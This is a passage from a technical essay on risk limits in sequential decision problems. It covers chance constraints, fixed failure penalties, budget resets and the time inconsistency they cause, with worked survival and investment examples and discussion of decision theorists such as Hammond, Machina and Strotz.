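If β = 1 and every possible sequence of disturbances has positive probability, this set is the ordinary kernel over the same period. Doyen and De Lara suggest levels such as 90 or 99 per cent because extreme events can make it pointless to insist on certainty. Abate and colleagues define the same set with β = 1 − ε, where ε is the probability of failure allowed over the whole period instead of in one step.

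In the three-state example, Doyen and De Lara set p = 0.01 and consider 40 steps from state 0. They report a survival probability of about 67 per cent, but their calculation swaps two transition probabilities, so the agent usually stays at 0 and faces a 1 per cent risk at every step. Under the dynamics they describe, the agent usually moves to an edge and back, so it faces that risk only about every other step. The correct survival probability is about 82 per cent, close to 0.99^20. All three states therefore meet a requirement of β = 0.80 at the start, and none meets β = 0.90.

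An agent can leave a stochastic viability kernel through bad luck alone. Suppose the required survival probability is β = 0.90. With probability 0.9 the agent reaches a good state from which it can survive with probability 0.98, and with probability 0.1 it reaches a bad state from which it can survive with probability at most 0.50. Its survival probability at the start is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.932, so the starting state is in the kernel, but the bad state is outside it.

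S_t(x) is an average of the values at the next step. If those values differ, some must be below the average, so an agent that starts at exactly β will leave the set in at least one branch. The ordinary kernel, where the allowed risk is zero, does not have this problem.

The maximally safe policy still works after the agent leaves the set, because it does not depend on β. A problem arises if the designer applies the limit β afresh from every state. No action meets the limit in the bad state, while in the good state the agent may trade safety for reward until its survival probability falls to 0.90. The total survival probability is then 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.86, below β. This is a budget reset with δ = 1 − β.

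### A fixed penalty for failure

All the rules so far restrict which actions the agent may take. A fixed penalty lets the agent take any action but charges it λ if it fails. The agent then maximises

E[R] − λ · P(F).

This objective is the expected value of R, with λ subtracted if the agent fails. The problem therefore has no constraint, and each branch can be solved separately. The only change to the Bellman equation is that entering a failure state has a value of −λ. As long as λ and the end date stay the same, solving the problem again later gives the same plan, apart from ties. Economists would call this an expected-utility problem, with death counted as a loss of λ.

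A fixed penalty can match the best plan under a chance constraint. Suppose the plan that maximises the penalised return has a failure probability of exactly δ, and write E*[R] for its expected return. Any other plan must satisfy

E[R] ≤ E*[R] − λ · (δ − P(F)).

If the other plan's P(F) is at most δ, its return cannot exceed E*[R], so the penalised plan is also the best under the chance constraint. Carpentier and colleagues prove a slightly more general version of this result, which they credit to Everett.

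In period two of the two-period example, the risky action gives a reward of 1 and carries a penalty of 0.1 × λ, so the agent takes it only if λ is below 10. In period one, the reward is 1.1. For any λ between 10 and 11, the agent therefore takes the risky action in period one and chooses the safe action in period two, which is the best plan for δ = 0.10. If it survives period one, it still prefers the safe action because λ has not changed, so it doesn't have to remember that it has already taken a risk.

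Not every plan corresponds to a penalty. The "squander or save" lottery has three ranges of λ.

| Penalty for bankruptcy | After a win | After a loss | Bankruptcy probability | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 21 | Squander | Squander | 0.460 | −23 |
| Between about 21 and 50 | Save | Squander | 0.365 | −21 |
| Above 50 | Save | Save | 0.185 | −12 |

Under the limit of 0.3, the best plan without randomising was to squander after a win and save after a loss, at an expected cost of −14. No penalty produces this plan. Mixing the plans in the last two rows can give the same bankruptcy probability, 0.28, at an expected cost of −16.75, so a penalised agent would always prefer one of those two plans.

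The best randomised plan, which uses the full 0.3 and has a cost of −17.75, does correspond to a penalty of exactly 50. At that penalty, the person is indifferent between squandering and saving after a loss, so the designer also has to specify the probability of squandering, which is 0.64. Yu and colleagues similarly note that, in learning under constraints, the action with the highest expected reward can violate the limit, so the best policy may have to choose a different one.

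### Retuning the penalty

A designer usually has a maximum failure probability in mind and adjusts the penalty λ until the policy meets it. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) gives an algorithm that does this automatically, improving the policy for the current λ while adjusting λ according to whether the policy exceeds the limit. Adjusting λ causes no time inconsistency if its value is fixed before the episode begins. The method cannot guarantee survival, because it assumes that some policy has a failure probability strictly below the limit, which is impossible when the limit is zero.

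Retuning λ during the episode, however, can push the failure probability above 0.10. Suppose the agent in the two-period example starts with λ = 10.5 and survives period one. Its planned failure probability is now zero. If it lowers λ to 9.5 to use the full 0.10 again, it takes the second risk, and its failure probability from the start rises to 0.19. The damaged agent would have to raise λ to meet the 0.10 limit. Continuing yields 10 and fails with probability 0.5, so the agent continues for any λ below 20. At λ = 20 it can randomise between continuing and aborting to bring its failure probability down to 0.10, and at any higher λ it aborts.

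Retuning the penalty λ causes the same changes of plan as resetting the budget, because each new λ represents δ applied to the current state alone. Carpentier and colleagues observe that the penalty needed later usually differs from the original, as their dam experiment showed. Yu and colleagues find that retuning also makes learning harder, because every change in the penalty changes the reward used for planning and therefore the estimated value of every state.

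The drawback of keeping λ fixed is that the total risk then depends on how many risky opportunities arise and how well they pay. With λ = 10.5, raising the payment in period two from 1 to 1.06 makes the agent take both risks, which increases the failure probability from 0.10 to 0.19. Geibel and Wysotzki object to penalties for this reason.

### The reward that failure takes away

Even with λ = 0, failure carries an implicit penalty, because an agent in an absorbing failure state receives no further reward. An agent that could have expected V_{t+1}(x′) from the next step onward loses that amount by failing, in addition to λ. Like λ, this implicit penalty requires no memory.

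In the original energy example, an agent that simply maximises its total reward over a fixed number of steps is already fairly careful. At level 2, exploring kills it with probability 0.1. With three steps left, it can feed and then explore twice for a reward of 2, while exploring immediately yields at most 1.9. It therefore feeds, and it also feeds when more steps remain, because dying would then forfeit more reward.

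The implicit penalty shrinks as the end approaches. With one or two steps left, the agent explores at level 2. On the last step, it has no future to lose, so it explores for a gain of 1 even at level 1, where exploring is certain to kill it. An explicit penalty above 10 would prevent both choices. Discounting has a similar effect on a long-lived agent. If rewards are at most 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.9, the whole future is worth at most 10, so the agent may accept a failure probability of almost 0.1 for an immediate gain of 1.

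When most future rewards are negative, an agent can score better by failing. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, thirty steps remain, and failure ends the episode. Failing now avoids a loss of 30, so the agent prefers it unless the failure penalty λ is above 30. A designer who sets λ without accounting for the future rewards and losses that failure cuts off may get a far more reckless agent than intended.

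### How the options compare

The table compares these rules with those from earlier sections, over N steps. Memory means anything the agent has to keep besides the date, its ordinary state and the fixed settings of the rule.

| Rule | Total failure probability | Reward | Memory | Where the agent can follow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the remaining budget | At most δ | Highest possible within δ | Remaining budget | Where the best failure probability at the start is at most δ |
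| Reset the budget at every step | Up to 1 − (1 − δ)^N | May be higher or lower than the original plan's | None | Only while some policy meets δ from the current state |
| Maximise CVaR with a carried threshold | No set limit | Best average over the worst fraction α | Threshold | Everywhere |
| Maximise nested CVaR | No set limit | Best nested value, often at the cost of average return | None | Everywhere |
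| State-wise survival constraint | Zero | Excludes every action that could lead to failure | None | In the viability kernel |
| Cap of ε per step | Up to 1 − (1 − ε)^N | Excludes actions above ε, even if rarely needed | None | Where every reachable state has a permitted action |
| Survival first, return second | Lowest possible | Decides only between equally safe actions | None | Everywhere |
| Survival within a tolerance τ per step | At most 1 − (1 − τ)^N · S_0 | Allows risks that cost little survival | None | Everywhere |
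| Fixed penalty λ | No set limit | Highest possible after penalties | None | Everywhere |

A fixed penalty comes closest to the carried budget without needing its memory. If the designer chooses λ at the start so that the failure probability equals δ, the agent gets the highest return possible within δ and never has to update λ. A replacement controller needs only the same λ. This result depends on an accurate model and a known starting state, and it may also require randomizing with a specified probability. If the model underestimates one risk, the agent may take that risk when it shouldn't, but the mistake does not distort its later choices through a stored budget.

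This will not satisfy someone who wants to limit the danger at every moment. With a penalty below 20, the damaged agent still continues at a failure probability of 0.5, as it would with a carried budget. A survival-first rule and a per-step cap of 0.10 both make it abort, and both would have made it plan from the start to abort.

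## Whether abandoning the plan is a mistake

Designers adopt most of these rules to keep the agent from abandoning its plan, so they assume that abandoning it would be a mistake. An agent that has survived the first risk in the two-period example could disagree, because that risk is over, a second risk of 0.10 is within its limit, and taking the second risk earns 1.

### The case for counting only what can still happen

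Suppose two agents reach period two. One took the risk in period one and survived, and the other chose the safe action. They now have the same options and the same possible futures. But under the original limit, the first must choose the safe action and the second may take the risk. This difference is hard to justify if choices should depend only on their consequences.

The economist Peter Hammond built a theory on this idea in 1988. He began, in a passage Isaac Levi quotes, with the "almost unquestioned hypothesis" that "acts are valued by their consequences". In Hammond's theory, an agent partway through a decision problem chooses as if the rest of the problem were a new one. For its choices to also match its plans in every such problem, its preferences must satisfy the *independence axiom*. The axiom says that an agent that prefers A to B must also prefer a chance p of A to the same chance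 of B, whatever outcome the two gambles share the rest of the time.

A chance constraint violates this axiom. Let A be the risky action in period two and B the safe one. On its own, A has a failure probability of 0.10, which is within the limit, and yields 1 more than B, so the agent prefers A. Now suppose the agent has a 0.1 probability of dying before it reaches this choice. The total failure probability is then 0.19 with A and 0.10 with B, so only B meets the limit.

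Hammond's argument therefore counts against the chance constraint itself rather than defending the reset, because an agent that uses such a constraint must either take account of branches that did not occur or abandon some of its plans. *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) restates the theory in terms of regret and concludes that preferences that violate independence are irrational.

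He illustrates this kind of error with an example from Leonard Savage. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems small. If he already owned the car, he would not pay $93.85 for a radio.

The damaged agent's choice has the same structure. The risk of continuing is small when assessed at the start and large when assessed after the damage, but the expected gain grows in the same proportion, so an agent with a fixed penalty for failure makes the same choice at both times.

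A rule that puts survival first and return second also satisfies the independence axiom, so the axiom does not require a finite penalty for ruin. Hammond needs a further condition, continuity, to exclude such rules and derive expected utility.

### The case for counting risk already borne

Many people's preferences violate independence, and some theorists think this is reasonable. Lotito reviews the debate in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* and describes a test by Howard Raiffa. An urn contains 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. An orange ball pays a fixed prize. A white ball gives a choice between a certain $1 million and a gamble that pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing.

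People usually plan to take the certain million after a white ball if the prize for an orange ball is also $1 million, and to gamble if it is nothing. But once someone has drawn a white ball, the choice is identical in both versions. A person who considers only what can still happen will therefore choose the same way in both and abandon one of the two plans.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, defends keeping both plans. As Lotito explains his view, the person has already borne the risk of drawing an orange ball, but that risk is still relevant, so they should keep comparing the whole distributions they compared before the draw. Machina also objects that the argument against such people is circular. According to a passage quoted in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990), the argument relies on a version of the separability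 between branches that they reject.

Machina's best-known example is a mother who has one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. After the toss she does not want to toss again, although her options are the same as before. She has good reason to take the first toss into account, because it already gave the losing child a fair chance.

In period two of the survival example, an agent that follows Machina compares total failure probabilities of 0.19 and 0.10 and chooses the safe action. An agent that tracks its remaining risk budget makes the same choice, because the budget reflects the risk it has already taken. But the agent still needs a reason to care about a death that did not happen. The mother cares about fairness to her other child, while an agent acting only for itself has no obvious equivalent reason.

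It is also unclear how far back the agent should look. If it took a risk of 0.10 yesterday in a separate episode, the usual chance constraint does not count that risk. If the designer had defined the episode as starting in period two, the agent would have its full risk budget there, even though the danger ahead would be the same. Anyone who argues for counting past risk therefore needs a reason to start the count at one point rather than another.

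*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that the answer depends on what the agent ultimately values. If its attitude to the whole range of possible outcomes is one of its goals, and not merely a means to better outcomes, then its behaviour over time does not show that it is irrational. For a risk limit, the question is whether the designer cares about the 0.10 limit itself, perhaps because of a promise to an insurer or regulator, or only about reducing the number of deaths. If the designer only wants fewer deaths, a fixed penalty serves that purpose without making the agent's choice depend on its past.

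### Three ways to deal with a later change of mind

The same conflict can arise without any risk, as it does with hyperbolic discounting. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) considers a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of goods over time and whose discounting makes the best plan change over time. Strotz describes three kinds of consumer. A "spendthrift" does not foresee the change and keeps replanning. A second foresees it and commits, by removing later options or penalizing them. A third foresees it but cannot commit, and looks for the best plan "among those that he will actually follow".

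In the two-period survival example, these three kinds of agent behave as follows.

| Agent | Period one | Period two, if alive | Failure probability | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resets without foreseeing it | Risky | Risky | 0.19 | 2.0 |
| Plans around the reset | Safe | Risky | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| Commits to the first plan | Risky | Safe | 0.10 | 1.1 |

Tomas Björk and Agatha Murgoci developed the approach in the middle row into a general method for random processes. They treat the agent at each date as a separate player in a game, who controls only that date's action. A rule is an *equilibrium* if no player wants to depart from it when all later players follow it.

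We can adapt this to a chance constraint by working backwards with two functions. Let J_t(x) be the expected return from state x, and f_t(x) the failure probability, when every player from time t on follows the rule. In a failure state, J is 0 and f is 1. The player at time t then solves

maximise over u: E[r_t + J_{t+1}(x′)], subject to E[f_{t+1}(x′)] ≤ δ.

The resulting action gives J_t and f_t, and the calculation moves back one step. The player has to accept later choices that may not be the best ones from its present point of view, whereas in the ordinary Bellman equation the agent can assume that they will be.

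The player in period two takes the risk, because it meets the limit of 0.10 and yields a reward of 1. So if the agent is alive in period two, J is 1 and f is 0.10. In period one, the safe action gives a total failure probability of exactly 0.10. If the first player takes the risk with probability m, the total rises to 0.10 + 0.09m, which exceeds the limit for any m above zero. The first player must therefore choose the safe action, giving up a reward of 1.1 so that the second can get a reward of 1.

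With ten periods, the effect is stronger. The player in the last period uses the whole budget, which leaves nothing for any earlier player. The agent therefore plays safe for the first nine periods and takes its only risk in the last, when the reward for it is smallest. An agent that did not foresee its resets would take the risk in every period.

An agent that foresees its later choices may still be unable to meet the risk limit. Suppose the limit is 0.10 and period one carries an unavoidable risk of 0.04. If the player in period two then takes a risk of 0.10, the total is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.10 = 0.136, and the player in period one cannot lower it. An agent that could commit would take the second risk with probability 0.625 and meet the limit exactly.

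### Keeping to a plan without being forced to

The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed in 1990 that an agent can keep to its plan without outside restraint. His *resolute* agent, as Lotito describes it, treats its initial evaluation as binding on its later choices, even when it would then prefer something else. In the survival example, a resolute agent takes the first risk and declines the second.

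The resolute agent and the agent that plans around its own reset both die with probability 0.10. The resolute agent always earns 1.1 and the other always earns 1, because the risky action yields its reward even if it is fatal. By the standards of the first period, the resolute agent does better in every outcome at no extra risk. An agent that cannot be resolute should therefore be willing to give up as much as 0.1 of its reward for a device that removes the second risky action.

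Strotz would not accept resolve as a substitute for such a device. He says it is not rational to obey a plan just because it was optimal at an earlier date. By period two, the resolute agent has already received its 1.1, and declining the second risk brings it no further benefit. McClennen replies that only an agent that will decline the second risk can take the first and stay within the limit.

Lotito shows that anyone who gives the usual answers to Raiffa's test must violate at least one of three principles: keeping to one's plans, ignoring the branches that did not occur, and judging plans only by the probabilities of their outcomes. The agent that resets without foreseeing it violates the first. Machina's agent and the resolute agent violate the second. The agent that plans around its later choices violates the third. In the survival example, this agent chooses a plan worth 1 over one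 worth 1.1 with the same risk of death, because it knows that it would not carry out the better one.

For software, the difference between restraint and resolve is small, because a designer can store the remaining budget and give the program no way to reset it. Strotz thinks people seldom bind themselves because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, and value keeping their options open. An agent that carries a remaining budget avoids this drawback of commitment, since it is bound only to the limit and can still change its actions when it learns something new.

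### The designer's count and the agent's

A designer who allows a failure probability of 0.10 often wants no more than about one in ten episodes to fail over many episodes. Over 1,000 episodes of the two-period example, the original plan loses 100 agents on average, all in period one, and the other 900 take no further risk. If those 900 reset their budgets instead, another 90 die on average, bringing the total to 190.

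The designer's limit covered all the episodes, including the 100 that had failed before period two. Each of the 900 agents that reached period two could correctly report a risk of 0.10 from then on, and one in ten of them died. That rate seems to meet the limit only because it leaves out the 100 earlier failures.

The designer can detect the difference by counting failures. If the true probability were 0.10, the count over 1,000 independent episodes would typically differ from 100 by about 9 or 10, so a count near 190 could not plausibly be chance. A surviving agent cannot make this check, because its record never includes a fatal failure.

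This gives a designer a reason to count past risk, which the single agent lacked. The deaths that a surviving agent escaped happened in other episodes and used up the risk budget. This reason holds whether or not the agent's own preferences are rational.

For the damaged agent, the reset lowers the number of failures instead of raising it. Over 1,000 episodes, about 50 agents are damaged. If they all continue as planned, 25 of them fail, which is well within the designer's limit.

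But if the machines carry crews, those 50 crews bear all the danger. A designer who wants to protect each crew should limit the risk in each situation from the start instead of relying on a reset.

### What re-optimising cost an investor

Rudloff, Street and Valladão (2014), in *Time Consistency and Risk Averse Dynamic Decision Models*, measured the cost of an unforeseen reset in an investment problem. An investor starts with 1 unit of wealth and divides it between cash and a risky asset. In each period, the asset gains 100 per cent or loses 50 per cent with equal probability. The investor maximises

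(1 − λ) · (expected final wealth) + λ · (average final wealth in the worst 5 per cent of cases),

where λ is the weight on the bad tail. We take λ = 0.5 and two periods first. The best plan puts half the wealth in the risky asset. After a loss, the investor moves everything into cash and finishes with 0.75. After a gain, the investor has 1.5 and puts all of it in the risky asset, finishing with 3 or 0.75. The gamble after a gain cannot lower the worst outcome, which is 0.75 in any case because of the other branch.

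An investor who solves the problem again after a gain no longer includes the branch with a loss. The gamble's worst outcome is now 0.75, compared with 1.5 in cash, so the investor moves everything into cash. All values below use the original criterion.

| Investor | Expected final wealth | Worst final wealth | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the plan | 1.3125 | 0.75 | 1.031 |
| Re-optimises without foreseeing it | 1.125 | 0.75 | 0.9375 |
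| Foresees re-optimising | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second investor loses 9.09 per cent of the planned value, the figure that Rudloff and colleagues report, and also does worse than someone who never buys the risky asset. The first purchase is worthwhile only if the investor will gamble again after a gain, so an investor who foresees the change of plan stays in cash from the start. The rover that set out for tunnel A and then turned to tunnel B made the same kind of mistake.

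With more periods, the loss can be much larger.

| Weight on the bad tail, λ | 2 periods | 5 periods | 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.60% | 0.63% | 0.08% |
| 0.5 | 9.09% | 29.24% | 28.12% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 10.81% | 67.58% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 63.09% |

The loss is zero for λ = 0, where the investor ignores risk, and for λ = 1, where the original and later plans both keep everything in cash. For λ = 0.9, the loss is zero over five periods and 63 per cent over ten, so a test over only a few periods can miss the problem.

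These figures come from an asset with an expected gain of 25 per cent per period, far more than ordinary investments offer, so they are not estimates of what real investors lose. They also depend on evaluating every choice by the investor's original criterion. Someone who thinks only the present criterion matters would say that the investor who moved into cash after a gain chose correctly, and that the mistake was made in the first period. Rudloff and colleagues lean towards this view. They object that the original plan makes a risk-averse investor act as if risk did not matter after a gain, and they recommend a nested criterion, which keeps everything in cash in this example.

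### What people do

Iancu and colleagues report that practitioners often reset, applying the same risk measure at every date to the remaining costs, because a single measure is easy to specify and calibrate. The common use of resetting therefore doesn't show that practitioners have considered and accepted the changes of plan it causes.

Experiments suggest that people reset only in some circumstances. Alex Imas's *The Realization Effect* (2016) distinguishes a paper loss, such as a fall in the price of shares that the investor still holds, from a realised loss, which is final. As Gagne and Dayan summarise the finding, people take more risk after a loss only if it is still a paper loss. This may be because people judge an open position together with its past losses, and start afresh once it has closed.

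Gagne and Dayan expect people to drop an earlier commitment more readily when past outcomes seem irreversible, or when the situation seems very different from when they made the commitment. They suggest testing this in their gridworld by selling insurance against unlucky moves before the task begins. One could then compare each person's willingness to pay with their later choices.

If they are right, people who have survived a danger may be especially likely to reset, because its outcome is settled. This is a guess, since the evidence concerns losses of money. No such experiment can show whether resetting is a mistake, because people may regret what they commonly do.

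### Which parts of the dispute are about facts

Some disagreements about resets have factual answers. A designer can calculate whether resetting will break a limit that covers all episodes, and can check the answer by counting failures. Another factual question is whether the agent foresaw the reset when it made its first choice. If it did not, it may end up worse off than under a plan that was available from the start, as the investor did. Both sides can call that a mistake, because even Strotz, who sees nothing irrational in changing one's mind, thinks a rational person must take that possibility into account.

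New information can also justify a change of plan, whether or not the risk limit should reset. If the agent discovers that the second risky action has a failure probability of 0.01 instead of 0.10, both sides will want it to plan again and will disagree only about which limit the new plan should use.

That disagreement is partly about values. Calculation cannot settle whether 25 expected deaths matter more when they all fall on 50 identifiable crews than when they are spread over 1,000. It also cannot settle whether a limit on failure is worth keeping for its own sake or only as a means of saving lives.

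People must also decide which judgement counts when their earlier and later ones differ. Strotz compares a person over time to a series of different individuals, and doubts that respecting that person's wishes has a clear meaning. He suggests trusting people's decisions about their own future, except the near future, where temptation is strongest. This favours the original plan, but Strotz meant it for impatience, and someone who has just survived a danger may understand that danger better than they did when they made the plan.

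The case for holding a machine to its designer's limit is stronger than the case for holding a climber to an earlier plan. The machine acts on the designer's behalf, and other people may rely on the limit. A climber who decides halfway up a mountain to accept a new risk has not promised anyone to avoid it, unless others are on the same rope.
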